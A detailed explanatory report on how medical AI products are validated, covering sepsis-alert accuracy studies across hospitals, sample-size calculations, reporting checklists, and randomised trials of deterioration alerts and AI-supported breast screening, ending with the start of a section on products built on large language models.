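Disease prevalence affects how often alerts are correct, even if the model ranks patients equally well. MetroHealth had the best AUROC of the four sites, but only 20% of its alerts were correct, compared with 26% of Oregon's, because sepsis was less than a third as common at MetroHealth. With Oregon's sepsis rate and the same sensitivity and specificity, about half of MetroHealth's alerts would have been correct. A change in prevalence can also worsen calibration. A model trained where 7% of patients have sepsis will tend to overestimate risk where 2% do, unless its inputs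 account for the difference.

Equipment and record-keeping affect a model's accuracy because the model receives only what a machine or a person has recorded. A new scanner may produce sharper or darker images than those in the training data, which Windecker and colleagues call an acquisition shift. Differences in records are harder to notice. At Mass General Brigham, staff had to match each of the sepsis model's inputs to its local equivalent, and they took a blank oxygen field to mean that the patient was breathing ordinary air. That is sensible if nurses always record oxygen when they give it, but in a hospital where they often forget, the model would underestimate how sick some patients on oxygen are.

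Laboratory speed had a large effect on how many sepsis cases Wong's study counted. In the first hour of a visit, the second version of Epic's model doesn't give reliable scores until a complete blood count is available. The researchers therefore excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria within that hour and had no blood count, which removed 10% of sepsis cases at Emory and 30% at Michigan. If these cases count as misses, the model's sensitivity at Michigan falls from 60% to about 42%. Excluding them may be fair, because a patient who arrives with sepsis leaves little time for an early warning, but a hospital manager who reads "60%" would probably not guess that it leaves out almost a third of the cases.

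### Shortcuts, leaks and drift

A model learns whatever patterns predict the diagnosis in its training data, including patterns that have nothing to do with the disease. Suppose a hospital uses a portable X-ray machine for patients who are too ill to leave their beds. A model could learn to recognise images from that machine and label them "pneumonia", and it would often be right. This shortcut would fail in a hospital that uses portable machines for everyone, but a test at the original hospital would not reveal the problem.

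The first Epic model seems to have used clinicians' behaviour as a shortcut. One of its inputs was antibiotics, which are a good sign that a doctor suspects an infection. In a news release quoted by Becker's, Jenna Wiens, who worked on the Kamran study, said that some of the data probably encoded this suspicion, "perhaps unintentionally". This shortcut is especially unhelpful because the model's most confident predictions are for patients whom staff have already identified.

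A leak is a fault in the test itself, in which information that should not have been available makes the score too high. Moons, Damen and colleagues (2025), in *PROBAST+AI*, define data leakage as the accidental use of development data in the evaluation. For instance, a developer might randomly divide 10,000 scans into a training set and a test set without noticing that some patients had several scans. The model could then recognise patients from its training data. Kamran and colleagues describe another form, label leakage, in which the input contains traces of the answer. In a sepsis model, this could be an antibiotic order that a doctor placed because of the sepsis. When a later study removes the leak, the score falls even though the product has not become worse.

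Label leakage is difficult to remove completely from sepsis research. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having a suspected infection only if clinicians had taken a culture and given antibiotics. This definition is standard in research, but it makes the "correct answer" partly a record of what clinicians did. A patient whose sepsis went entirely unrecognised and untreated therefore does not count as a sepsis case. An alert could help these patients the most, but the study can't show whether the model finds them.

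Accuracy can also drift within one hospital as the local population ages, the laboratory replaces an analyser, or doctors start ordering a test earlier. The product itself may cause drift. If staff respond to alerts by taking more cultures and giving more antibiotics, more of the flagged patients will meet the definition of sepsis, and the model will appear more accurate. Wong and colleagues checked for this and found that sepsis rates had not changed after the new version went live, which is reassuring. Dutta and colleagues calculated the AUROC for each week of their study and detected no drift, but the study lasted less than six months.

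Training the model on each hospital's own records, as Epic's second version allows, should reduce several of these problems. The second version had AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.86 in Epic's internal tests, and the outside results are about as good. The first version's score fell sharply outside the company. Dutta and colleagues think local training may explain this, but Wong and colleagues could not test the idea because all four of their sites had trained the model locally. Local training also gives each health system a slightly different model, so a good result at Emory is weaker evidence about a hospital in Ohio than it would be if both ran identical software.

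### A sound accuracy study, step by step

The researchers begin by writing down the intended use: which patients, which condition, who will see the output and what that person is supposed to do. This determines what counts as a success. Suppose a sepsis score passes the threshold on Monday and the patient develops sepsis on Friday. That is a correct prediction if the score is meant to put patients on a watch list, but closer to a false alarm if it is meant to send a nurse to the bedside immediately. A seller can therefore truthfully quote very different figures for the same score. In Wong's study, staff would have to evaluate between 4 and 8 alerts to find one patient who developed sepsis at any later point in the stay, but between 24 and 69 to find one who developed it within four hours.

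Next, they freeze the product. The model and its settings should not change until the study ends, and the report should give the version number. If a hospital trains the model locally, it has to finish training and then test on later patients. Mass General Brigham trained the Epic model on visits from January to May 2023 and tested it on visits from March to August 2024, without altering it in between.

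The patients should come from several sites that did not contribute to development, because a single outside hospital might happen to suit the model. Wong and colleagues, for example, found an AUROC of 0.92 at MetroHealth but 0.82 at Michigan. Researchers should include every eligible patient who arrives during a set period, because they tend to pick clear cases when they choose patients by hand. Including consecutive patients also preserves the true prevalence, which affects the predictive value.

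Accuracy studies also need a reference standard, a method for deciding who really has the condition. The people who apply it should not see the product's output, since a doctor who knows that the software flagged a scan may look harder for a tumour. For sepsis, the best available method is for physicians to review each record, but this is impractical for 200,000 visits, so large studies use computer rules instead. Dutta and colleagues applied three accepted definitions of sepsis to the same patients and scores. The AUROC was 0.85 under the definition that US public health officials use for surveillance, 0.89 under the usual research definition and 0.94 under one based on Medicare's quality measure. This range is nearly as wide as the range between Wong's four sites. Two studies of a sepsis product can therefore produce different results just because they define sepsis differently.

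The threshold has to be fixed before anyone sees the results. Otherwise the researchers can try every threshold and report the one that gives the best result. Wong and colleagues had a good reason to choose their thresholds afterwards, because they wanted equal sensitivity at each site, and the thresholds ranged from 14 to 37. Their study therefore shows what the model can achieve with a well-chosen threshold, but not what would happen at a hospital that copied its threshold from another one. At Emory, a threshold of 14 would have caught more cases of sepsis but raised many more false alarms, while at Michigan a threshold of 37 would have missed more cases.

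In the analysis, the researchers report sensitivity, specificity and predictive value with confidence intervals, and check calibration as well as ranking. A buyer can't assume a score is a probability. Dutta and colleagues note that a score of 60 from the Epic model does not mean a 60% risk of sepsis, and they judged the model's calibration relatively poor. They also found it offered a net benefit only at low thresholds, where a hospital must regard false alarms as fairly harmless.

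Accuracy should also be reported for subgroups, clinical as well as demographic. Neither of the two large studies of the second version found that the model clearly failed for any group defined by sex, race or ethnicity, but accuracy depended strongly on how ill the patients were. At Mass General Brigham, the AUROC for predicting sepsis in the following eight hours was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care.

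The last stage is a silent run on live patients, as in the Mass General Brigham study. The model scored every adult patient every 15 minutes, and the system stored the scores without showing them to clinicians. At the threshold that best balanced sensitivity and specificity, the model would have flagged 21% of visits and caught 82% of sepsis cases. About one flag in nine would have been correct, and half of the correct ones would have come at least 3.4 hours before sepsis began. The researchers picked this threshold after seeing the data, but the results still give a hospital a realistic idea of the workload before any nurse receives an alert.

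The silent run is best done before the product goes live, because it may not be possible afterwards. Wong and colleagues would have preferred to run both versions of the Epic model silently, but their hospitals already depended on the alerts and could not turn them off. Even very good results from a silent run are evidence only of accuracy, not of benefit to patients.

### How many patients a study needs

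The precision of a sensitivity estimate depends on the number of sick patients in the study, since sensitivity is calculated only among them. The usual approximation for the number needed is

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

where p is the expected sensitivity, d is the acceptable margin of error, and 1.96 is the multiplier for a 95% confidence interval. Suppose that a company expects its product to have a sensitivity of 90% and wants to estimate it to within 5 percentage points. The formula gives 3.84 × 0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 0.0025, or about 138.3, so the study needs 139 sick patients. If 2% of patients have the condition, the researchers have to enrol about 6,950 consecutive patients to find them.

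| Expected sensitivity | Margin of error | Sick patients needed | Consecutive patients at 2% prevalence | Consecutive patients at 10% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | ±5 points | 139 | 6,950 | 1,390 |
| 80% | ±5 points | 246 | 12,300 | 2,460 |
| 90% | ±2 points | 865 | 43,250 | 8,650 |

These are minimum figures. A study of 6,950 patients at 2% prevalence will contain 139 sick patients on average, but there is nearly an even chance that it will contain fewer. To be 95% sure of reaching 139, the researchers would need to enrol about 8,000 patients. Measuring accuracy within a subgroup requires a larger study. If a quarter of the patients are over 75 and the company wants the same precision for them alone, it needs about 27,800 patients in total, assuming the condition is equally common at all ages.

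By comparison, the median study in the FDA summaries that Lin and colleagues reviewed had 300 people. At 2% prevalence, a study of that size would include about six people with the condition. If the product caught all six, its true sensitivity could still plausibly be below 70%.

When a disease is rare, measuring specificity takes far fewer patients than measuring sensitivity. The same 6,950 patients would include about 6,800 without the condition, enough to estimate a specificity near 90% to within 0.7 points. A company can save money when measuring sensitivity by using a test set in which half the people are ill, but the known cases in such a set are often the obvious ones.

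Repeated measurements do not solve the problem. At Michigan, Epic's second version typically produced 93 scores per visit, but 93 scores from one patient contain much less information than one score from each of 93 patients, so Dutta and colleagues accounted for repeated data from the same person in their confidence intervals.

A large sample also doesn't make up for a lack of sites. At Michigan, with more than 32,000 visits, the confidence interval for the AUROC ran from 0.81 to 0.83. At MetroHealth it ran from 0.92 to 0.93. Both estimates are precise, but either would have been a poor prediction of the other. A confidence interval accounts for chance in which patients are sampled from one hospital, but not for differences between hospitals.

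### Reporting guidelines and judging a study

Researchers have produced several checklists to make accuracy studies easier to assess. One of these, STARD-AI, is for studies of diagnostic accuracy, such as whether software detects fractures on X-rays. More than 240 people helped to develop it (Sounderajah, Guni and Liu, 2025, *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*). It adds or modifies 18 items in an older checklist for diagnostic tests of all kinds. Researchers have to report where the data came from, who labelled them and how experienced those people were, whether the threshold for a positive result was set in advance, and how they chose the sample size. They also have to report whether the condition is as common in the data as it is among the intended patients, and how any outside test data differ from the training data.

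TRIPOD+AI is the equivalent for models, including sepsis scores, that estimate the probability of a condition or a future event. It applies whether the model uses AI or traditional statistics. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* summarises it as requiring transparent descriptions of the data sources, participants, predictors and performance.

Both are rules about disclosure. A team could satisfy the relevant items in full by testing a model on 40 patients from the hospital that built it and saying so clearly, but the study would be nearly useless. A team can also use a checklist without completing it. One group that filled in *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist* for a study based on acoustic recordings left the entries for sample size, bias and fairness, study registration and funding blank. According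 to *TRIAGE*, which covers diagnostic AI more widely, papers frequently omit how the researchers chose the threshold, handled missing data or measured uncertainty. Blank entries on a checklist make such omissions visible, but a reader without one might not notice them.

PROBAST+AI is for judging the study itself. It has 16 questions about how well the developers built a model and 18 about whether an evaluation is likely to give a biased estimate of its performance. The reader also considers whether the patients, predictors and outcome match the use in question, because a flawless study of emergency patients may say little about intensive care. Several of the evaluation questions correspond to faults described above:

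- Were the predictors available at the time when the model is meant to be used?
- Did the researchers determine the outcome without knowledge of the predictors?
- Was the sample large enough?
- Did they keep development data out of the test?
- Did they assess calibration and net benefit as well as ranking?

Epic's original evaluation would probably do badly on the second question, since the model used antibiotics as a predictor and the company used clinicians' orders to date the outcome. The newer studies still have part of this problem, because the second version of the model also takes medication as an input and the research definition of sepsis depends on antibiotics. Wong and colleagues followed TRIPOD+AI and discuss this limitation, which doesn't remove it but lets readers decide how much to discount the result.

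Most published studies fall further short of the standard. Moons and colleagues report that reviews of AI prediction models have consistently found most studies to be poorly conducted and poorly reported, with common faults including small samples and badly handled missing data. This is true even for sepsis, one of the most heavily studied uses of medical AI. *Prediction models for mortality in patients with sepsis* found 235 models that predict which sepsis patients will die. Most of the studies behind them had a high risk of bias, and few of the models had undergone rigorous external validation.

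## How is benefit to patients tested, and what have trials found?

To test whether a product benefits patients, researchers compare the health of patients treated with and without it, ideally assigning them to the two groups at random. Results so far are mixed. One warning system for hospital patients appears to have reduced deaths, while another made no measurable difference. In breast screening, AI helped radiologists find more cancers with much less work, but researchers don't yet know whether it saves lives.

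### Why an accurate alert may help nobody

Imagine 1,000 hospital patients who will come to serious harm if their care continues as usual. Suppose an alert flags 80% of them, and half of those alerts arrive before staff notice the problem. Staff act on 60% of the early alerts, and treatment prevents the harm in 20% of those cases. The alert then prevents harm to 1,000 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.2 = 48 patients, or about 5%.

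Raising the sensitivity from 80% to 90% would help six more patients, while persuading staff to act on 90% of the early alerts instead of 60% would help 24 more. If no treatment works, the alert helps nobody, however accurate it is.

These figures are invented, but real products also lose much of their potential benefit at each step. The first Epic sepsis model was accurate mainly after clinicians had already begun to respond. In *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest*, staff reassessed or treated only 48.4% of the flagged patients within 24 hours, although some of the others may not have needed either.

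Like the 2022 study of TREWS, this one grouped patients by whether staff had acted on the alerts. It compared the 1,409 flagged patients whom staff reassessed or treated in time with the 1,497 who didn't get a timely response. Cardiac arrests were about half as common in the first group (1.06% against 2.07%). But every patient in the comparison had triggered an alert, so there was no group without the product. The grouping could also make the first group look healthier, because a patient whose heart stopped an hour after the alert, before anyone came, could be counted in the second. Adjusting for age or illness doesn't solve either problem.

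### Early studies in live care

Before a large trial, developers need a small prospective study in which clinicians can see the product's output. DECIDE-AI, a 2022 reporting guideline, covers this stage. Researchers following it describe who used the product, how it fitted into their work, how often they followed its advice, what errors and harms occurred, and whether anyone changed the software during the study. Such a study is too small to show that the product improves patients' health, but it can reveal practical problems, such as alerts going to the wrong person.

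*RWJBarnabas sees 15% drop in mortality with Epic predictive tool*, an article in Becker's Hospital Review, describes how RWJBarnabas Health, a hospital group in New Jersey, tested the Epic Deterioration Index, which estimates a patient's risk of serious decline. A committee began validating the index at the group's main hospital in February 2023. The team adjusted the index because it was too sensitive, and decided to send alerts to the rapid response team, which attends deteriorating patients anywhere in the hospital, instead of to the patient's own doctor or nurse. A study of accuracy alone could not have shown who should receive the alerts.

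### Randomising patients, clinicians or wards

Randomly assigning individual patients is the simplest design and needs the fewest people. It suits products that deal with one patient at a time, such as software that reads a scan. It works less well for ward alerts because the same nurses look after both groups. A nurse who learns from the alerts to watch for rapid breathing will watch for it in every patient. This is called contamination, and it usually makes a product look less useful than it is. Alerts can also draw staff away from the comparison group, whose care is then worse than usual, making the product look better than it is.

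Researchers can reduce contamination by running cluster trials, which randomise clinicians, wards or whole hospitals instead of individual patients. These trials need more patients, and with only a few dozen wards, chance can easily leave one group with sicker patients. Patients also move between wards, taking the effects of their earlier care with them.

In a stepped-wedge trial, every ward eventually gets the product, in a random order. This design may appeal to a hospital that has already decided to buy. *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) is a protocol for such a trial at several Korean hospitals, by a team that includes staff of VUNO, a company in Seoul. The analysis of a stepped-wedge trial has to account for changes over time, because most patients treated with the product are treated later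 than most of those treated without it.

### Choosing an endpoint

Death is the most important outcome and the hardest to misrecord, but counting only deaths in hospital can be misleading. That number falls if doctors move dying patients to a hospice sooner, even if nobody lives longer. Counting all deaths over a fixed period avoids this. *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024) did so in a randomised trial with 39 physicians and 15,965 patients. Physicians in the intervention group received a warning when software estimated from a heart tracing that a patient was at high risk of dying. In that group, 3.6% of patients died within 90 days, compared with 4.3% in the control group. The estimated reduction in risk was 17% (95% confidence interval 1% to 30%), so the benefit could be very small. The researchers aren't sure how the warnings prevented deaths,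 though high-risk patients in the intervention group did receive more intensive care.

Surrogate endpoints allow much smaller trials. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a trial of colonoscopy software with 685 patients. Doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into bowel cancer, in 54.8% of patients with the software and 40.4% without it. The gain was mostly in small adenomas, few of which ever become cancer, and the trial did not measure cancers or deaths.

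Combining several outcomes gives researchers more events to count, but it makes sense only if all the outcomes are bad. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (Gallo, Shieh and colleagues, 2024) combined response-team calls, transfers to intensive care and cardiac arrests, and treated a fall in the total as an improvement. At RWJBarnabas, which used the same Epic index, response-team calls rose, and the hospitals regarded the extra calls as part of how the system saved lives. Either interpretation can be reasonable, so the number of calls is a poor measure of benefit.

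### Protocols and reporting standards

A team that publishes its plan before seeing the results can't switch unnoticed to a more favorable endpoint. SPIRIT-AI lists what the protocol for a trial of an AI product should contain, and CONSORT-AI does the same for the report of the results. Both date from 2020 and extend older guidelines for trials of all kinds. Under CONSORT-AI, researchers should state which version of the software they used, how they handled missing or poor data, how the output contributed to decisions and what they learned about the software's errors.

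*Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration* (Rossetti, 2025) includes a completed checklist for the trial of CONCERN, a warning system for hospital patients. The team used version 1.5 throughout, although the protocol allowed a new version every three months. They had planned to analyse whole wards over time, but switched to individual patients because so many moved between wards. The published protocol lets readers see both changes. The checklist's entry on errors is less helpful, because the researchers counted only failures to produce the hourly score and left out scores that were wrong.

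A 2022 review of 41 randomised trials of machine learning in health care found that none met every CONSORT-AI standard, according to *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2024).

### Three warning systems for hospital patients

CONCERN bases its predictions largely on how nurses behave. A nurse who is worried about a patient may check vital signs every two hours when the ward's policy requires only every six, or may hold back a scheduled drug. The software looks for such patterns and puts a green, yellow or red icon beside the patient's name in the electronic record. Doctors and nurses can click the icon for details or ignore it.

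Rossetti and colleagues tested CONCERN for a year at each of two health systems in the northeastern US. They assigned 37 wards and intensive care units to show the CONCERN icon and 37 to continue as usual, and analysed 60,893 hospital stays. The death rate was 0.55% with the icon and 0.95% without it. According to NEJM Clinician, this amounts to one death avoided for every 250 patients.

The raw rates probably exaggerate the benefit. By chance, the usual-care group had 12 intensive care units and the CONCERN group only 9, and patients in intensive care die more often. After adjusting for this and for differences between patients, the researchers estimated that CONCERN reduced the risk of death by 36% (confidence interval 22% to 47%), compared with the 42% implied by the raw rates. A 36% reduction would still be a large benefit, avoiding about one death for every 300 patients.

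A more serious concern is that the researchers counted only the first bad event in each stay. If a patient made an unplanned move to intensive care and then died there, the analysis recorded a transfer but not a death. Unplanned transfers were 25% more likely with CONCERN. They can't explain the whole difference in deaths, because there were about 60 more transfers than the usual-care rate would predict, compared with about 130 fewer deaths. But total deaths in each group would have been a better measure. The researchers also excluded patients who received do-not-resuscitate or comfort-care orders before any bad event. If the icon prompted earlier conversations about such orders, more dying patients would have been excluded from the CONCERN group.

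CONCERN's developers ran the trial themselves, in the two health systems whose records they had used to build the tool. CONCERN may work less well elsewhere. In UCSF CODEX's *Q&A with Kelly Gleason, PhD, RN, FAAN, on the CONCERN study*, nurse researcher Kelly Gleason points out that charting habits vary between hospitals and even between nurses on the same unit.

CoMET (Continuous Monitoring of Event Trajectories) estimates a patient's risk from heart monitors, laboratory results and vital signs, and displays the score on a screen. Its trial took place on an 85-bed cardiology floor at the University of Virginia. The protocol, *Predictive Monitoring–Impact in Acute Care Cardiology Trial (PM-IMPACCT)* (Keim-Malpass, Ratcliffe and colleagues, 2021), says that small groups of rooms would be randomised, with new assignments every two months. Research staff would discuss the scores on ward rounds.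 If a score rose by two or more within three hours, the guidelines suggested that a nurse assess the patient but did not require anyone to act.

*A randomized controlled trial of artificial intelligence-based analytics for clinical deterioration* (Keim-Malpass, Ratcliffe and colleagues, February 2026) covered 10,422 visits and found no improvement. Poor accuracy may not be the reason. *AI tool shows promise in predicting deteriorating patient condition*, from AONL, an organisation for nurse leaders, describes a tool that accurately predicted deterioration in a randomised trial of more than 10,400 visits, apparently the same trial.

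CoMET may have found no benefit because the display doesn't help, or contamination may have hidden a benefit, since the same staff worked in neighbouring rooms with and without the display. The choice of endpoint may also have hidden a benefit. The researchers measured hours free from deterioration during the first 21 days, and an emergency transfer to intensive care ended the count, so a transfer that saved someone's life would have counted against the display. Counting transfers this way could greatly change a trial's result. If the CONCERN researchers had combined deaths with unplanned transfers to intensive care, their rates would have been 2.1% and 2.3%, a much less impressive difference.

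RWJBarnabas hospitals set the Epic index to notify the rapid response team automatically when a patient reached the highest risk level. In a non-randomised study, RWJBarnabas Health (2026) compared outcomes for 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 hospitals before and after this change. Deaths fell from 23.1% to 18.6%, and the share of stays with a response-team call rose from 25.3% to 37.5%.

A before-and-after study can show that deaths fell, but not why. *Evaluation of the effects of implementing an electronic early warning score system* (Bonnici, Gerry and colleagues, 2016) warns that other events at the same time can distort such comparisons. RWJBarnabas trained its staff as part of the project, and it was finishing a move to Epic's record system around the time it began testing the index. The patients seem to have changed too. The raw figures imply a 24% fall in the odds of death, but adjusting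 for patients' risk reduced this to 18%. The index could also have started to flag milder cases, for example because nurses recorded vital signs more often after their training. The death rate among flagged patients would then fall even if care did not improve.

The researchers credit the combination of training, alerts and response teams. The senior author, Stephen O'Mahony, said the benefit was "not produced by an algorithm but by the partnership around the algorithm". That is plausible, and if it's right, a hospital that buys only the software shouldn't expect the same result.

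| | CONCERN | CoMET | RWJBarnabas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Cluster trial of 74 units | Cluster trial of rooms on one floor | Before-and-after study of 11 hospitals |
| Size | 60,893 stays | 10,422 visits | 23,132 high-risk patients |
| How staff learned of the risk | Coloured icon in the record | Score on a screen | Automatic notice to a response team |
| Result | Deaths 0.55% with the icon, 0.95% without | No improvement | Deaths 23.1% before, 18.6% after |
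| Main doubt | Counted deaths only as a first event | Same staff treated both groups | Other changes at the same time |

Sending a team may well work better than displaying a score, but these studies differ in too many other ways to settle the question. Some passive displays have also helped patients. CONCERN used a passive icon, and the hospitals did not change their policies on how to respond. Keim-Malpass and colleagues also cite a randomised trial in more than 3,000 very small newborn babies, in which displaying a risk score reduced deaths by 20%.

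Earlier research is also inconclusive. *Effects of Real-Time Automated Clinical Deterioration Alert and Trigger Systems* (Chua, Azimirad and Chia, 2025) reviewed 18 studies of automated alerts, of which only two were randomised and 15 were before-and-after comparisons. The pooled estimate was a 20% reduction in the risk of dying in hospital, but the confidence interval ran from a 38% reduction to a 5% increase. The search ended in April 2024, before the CONCERN results appeared.

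### MASAI: a large trial in breast screening

The MASAI trial shows that researchers can run a very large randomised trial of medical AI. In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the trial's AI group, software first scored each scan for risk. One radiologist read the low-risk scans and two read the high-risk ones, with the software marking suspicious areas. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) reports that between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned more than 100,000 women at four sites to AI-supported reading or ordinary double reading.

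According to Sánchez's review, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, while scan readings fell by 44%. Finding more cancers isn't always good, because some grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm, a problem called overdiagnosis. The final results therefore concern interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screen and before the next one is due. These cancers are often aggressive, and some were visible on the earlier scan.

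Over two years, 82 of the 53,043 women in the AI group had interval cancers, compared with 93 of the 52,872 in the control group. In *AI support in breast cancer screening*, Lund University, which led the trial, describes this as 12% fewer. The figure is correct for these women, but the difference could easily be due to chance. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) gives a confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18 for the ratio of the two groups' rates, which is compatible with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise.

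The trial did establish non-inferiority, meaning that it ruled out an increase in interval cancers larger than the researchers had agreed in advance to accept. A screening programme short of radiologists can therefore save almost half of their reading work without a large rise in missed cancers.

The results for sensitivity look stronger, at 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, but are harder to interpret. Radiologists found 76 more cancers at screening in the AI group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Two randomised groups of this size should have had roughly the same number of cancers, so most of the other 65 would probably have appeared after the two years or not at all. Finding cancers that would have appeared later may save lives, while finding those that would never have appeared leads to needless treatment, and both raise the measured sensitivity. Further screening rounds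 should help to separate them. Sánchez notes that neither overdiagnosis nor deaths from breast cancer was an endpoint.

The trial also tested only one AI system with one type of mammography machine in one country. Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a breast radiologist in Barcelona, adds in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026) that the radiologists were moderately to highly experienced, so less experienced ones might get different results. Many Swedish regions have already started using AI in screening.

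### How many patients a trial needs

The rarer an outcome is, the more patients researchers need to detect a change in it. The usual approximation for the number in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of patients who have a bad outcome without and with the product. The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. Suppose that a product reduces bad outcomes from 2.0% to 1.5%. The formula gives 7.84 × (0.0196 + 0.014775) ÷ 0.000025, or about 10,800 patients per group.

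A cluster trial needs more patients, because patients on the same ward share staff and habits and so tend to have similar outcomes. The intracluster correlation (ICC) measures this similarity, and is 0 when patients on the same ward are no more alike than patients on different wards. Researchers allow for it by multiplying the sample size by 1 + (m − 1) × ICC, where m is the number of patients per cluster. With 100 patients per cluster and an ICC of 0.01, the multiplier is 1.99. The trial then needs about 21,500 patients, or 215 clusters, per group.

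| Bad outcomes without and with the product | Patients per group, randomised individually | Patients per group, clusters of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% and 15% | 900 | 1,800 |
| 10% and 7.5% | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| 2% and 1.5% | 10,800 | 21,500 |
| 1% and 0.75% | 21,800 | 43,300 |

Every row is for a product that prevents a quarter of bad outcomes, which is optimistic. The imaginary alert at the start of this section prevented about 5%. If 2% of patients had bad outcomes without the alert, a trial would need more than 300,000 patients per group to detect a 5% reduction.

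These calculations help to explain the trial results above. CoMET's 10,422 visits would have given only about a 50% chance of detecting a fall in deaths from 2.0% to 1.5%, even before allowing for clustering. The trial therefore can't rule out a modest effect on deaths, although its main endpoint was more common. To confirm the 12% difference in interval cancers in MASAI, researchers would need about 590,000 women per group, so a larger trial is unlikely to do so soon.

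Large clusters are especially inefficient. CONCERN had about 820 stays per unit, which at a correlation of 0.01 would make the multiplier about 9. Yet the confidence interval for its effect on deaths is hardly wider than if all 446 deaths were independent. Either deaths barely clustered within units once the researchers had adjusted for intensive care, or their adjustment for clustering was too weak. If it was too weak, the published interval understates the uncertainty about the benefit.

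RWJBarnabas, by contrast, could have run a fairly small trial, because its patients were so ill. Detecting a fall in deaths from 23.1% to 18.6% takes only about 1,300 patients per group if researchers randomise individuals. The software could have notified the response team for a random half of the patients who reached the highest risk level, while the rest received ordinary care. Some doctors would object to withholding a warning, but until someone tests the alerts, nobody knows whether patients are worse off without them.

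### A proposal for staged evidence

Abulibdeh and colleagues want AI devices to pass through stages, as new drugs do. Before clearance, the maker would test the device on existing records from diverse patients. Around the time of clearance, it would run a prospective study of at least 500 patients in live care, with endpoints for safety and usability. After clearance, it would run a trial of at least 2,000 patients at several centres, with patient-centred endpoints and subgroup analyses.

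The order is sensible, but Abulibdeh and colleagues give weak reasons for the numbers. They defend 500 patients by noting that most of the 34 registered trials they found were smaller, which shows what companies have done but not how many patients a study needs. Still, 500 is a reasonable size for the purpose. A study that large can measure how often staff follow the advice, to within about 4 percentage points, and reveal common problems, but it can't rule out rare harms. If none of the 500 patients came to serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 170.

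The figure of 2,000 patients is harder to defend, because a trial with 1,000 in each group would have only about a 13% chance of detecting a fall in bad outcomes from 2.0% to 1.5%. It would have an 80% chance of detecting a benefit only if the product cut the rate from 2.0% to about 0.6%, which few treatments achieve. A trial of this size would be adequate only where bad outcomes are common, as among the high-risk patients at RWJBarnabas.

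Abulibdeh and colleagues also expect 2,000 patients to be enough to detect differences between subgroups. If a quarter of the patients are in a particular subgroup, each arm will include only about 250 of them, far too few for most outcomes. A fixed minimum is risky because a company could meet it, find no significant difference and report that the product is equally safe for everyone. It would be better to require each company to calculate its sample size from the expected rate of the outcome and the smallest benefit worth having. For many products, the required number would be far above 2,000, and the expense would discourage companies from running the trial at all.

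### When a randomised trial is unnecessary

A trial of patient outcomes adds little if a product finds the same patients as an existing test and doctors already know that treating those patients works. Sánchez describes software that detects diabetic eye disease without a specialist. In a study of 900 people with diabetes, the software had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%. Effective treatment for the disease already exists, so an accuracy study gives a clinic most of the evidence it needs, as long as the people the software flags see an eye doctor. In MASAI, by contrast, AI led radiologists to find additional cancers, and nobody knew whether finding them would help.

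Software that only measures something may not need an outcome trial either. If a program measures heart size on a scan, which a doctor previously did by hand, the main question is whether its measurements match those of careful experts.

Updates are harder to test because, as Abulibdeh and colleagues acknowledge, the version in a trial may be obsolete by the time the trial ends. MASAI used version 1.7 of Transpara. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared it with version 2.1 on Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave the highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, compared with 87.1% for the older one, but did no better on interval cancers. Repeating a trial of 100,000 women for every update would be impractical, so an accuracy comparison is a reasonable substitute. But a new version can also change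 the workflow. In MASAI, the highest score determined which scans two radiologists would read, so a version that gives that score more often would save less work.

Researchers can sometimes get good evidence of cause and effect without randomising anyone. Gallo and colleagues studied the Epic Deterioration Index at one hospital using regression discontinuity, which compares patients whose scores are just high enough to trigger an alert with patients whose scores are just too low. The two groups are almost equally ill, so a sudden difference in outcomes at the threshold probably comes from the alert. The proportion of patients who had a response-team call, a transfer to intensive care or a cardiac arrest was 10.4 percentage points lower just above the threshold than just below it. This method is much more convincing than a before-and-after comparison, but the result applies only to patients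 near the threshold, and the sickest patients, for whom an alert might matter most, score far above it.

The case for a randomised trial is strongest when a product's benefit depends on how people respond to it, as with ward alerts and treatment advice. Such trials are possible even for software that changes quickly. Researchers in Kenya, for example, have run a randomised trial of AI Consult, a tool for clinicians built on a large language model.

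## How should products built on large language models be validated?

Products built on large language models need the same evidence as other medical AI, plus repeated testing, because their answers vary and a supplier can change the underlying model. Field studies in Kenya and Nigeria suggest that reviewing the notes clinicians write with these products is a poor way to judge the products. In both countries, reviewers preferred the notes written with AI, but measures closer to the patient showed no clear improvement.

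### What makes these products harder to test

A large language model is software that has learned to produce text from a huge amount of existing text. A sepsis alert takes a fixed list of measurements and returns a number, whereas a product built on a language model may accept anything a doctor or patient types and return a diagnosis, a letter or another question. HLTH's *FDA Explores Regulatory Framework for Generative AI Medical Devices* (2026) lists open-ended requests, many tasks, and different responses to similar inputs as the main differences from conventional software.

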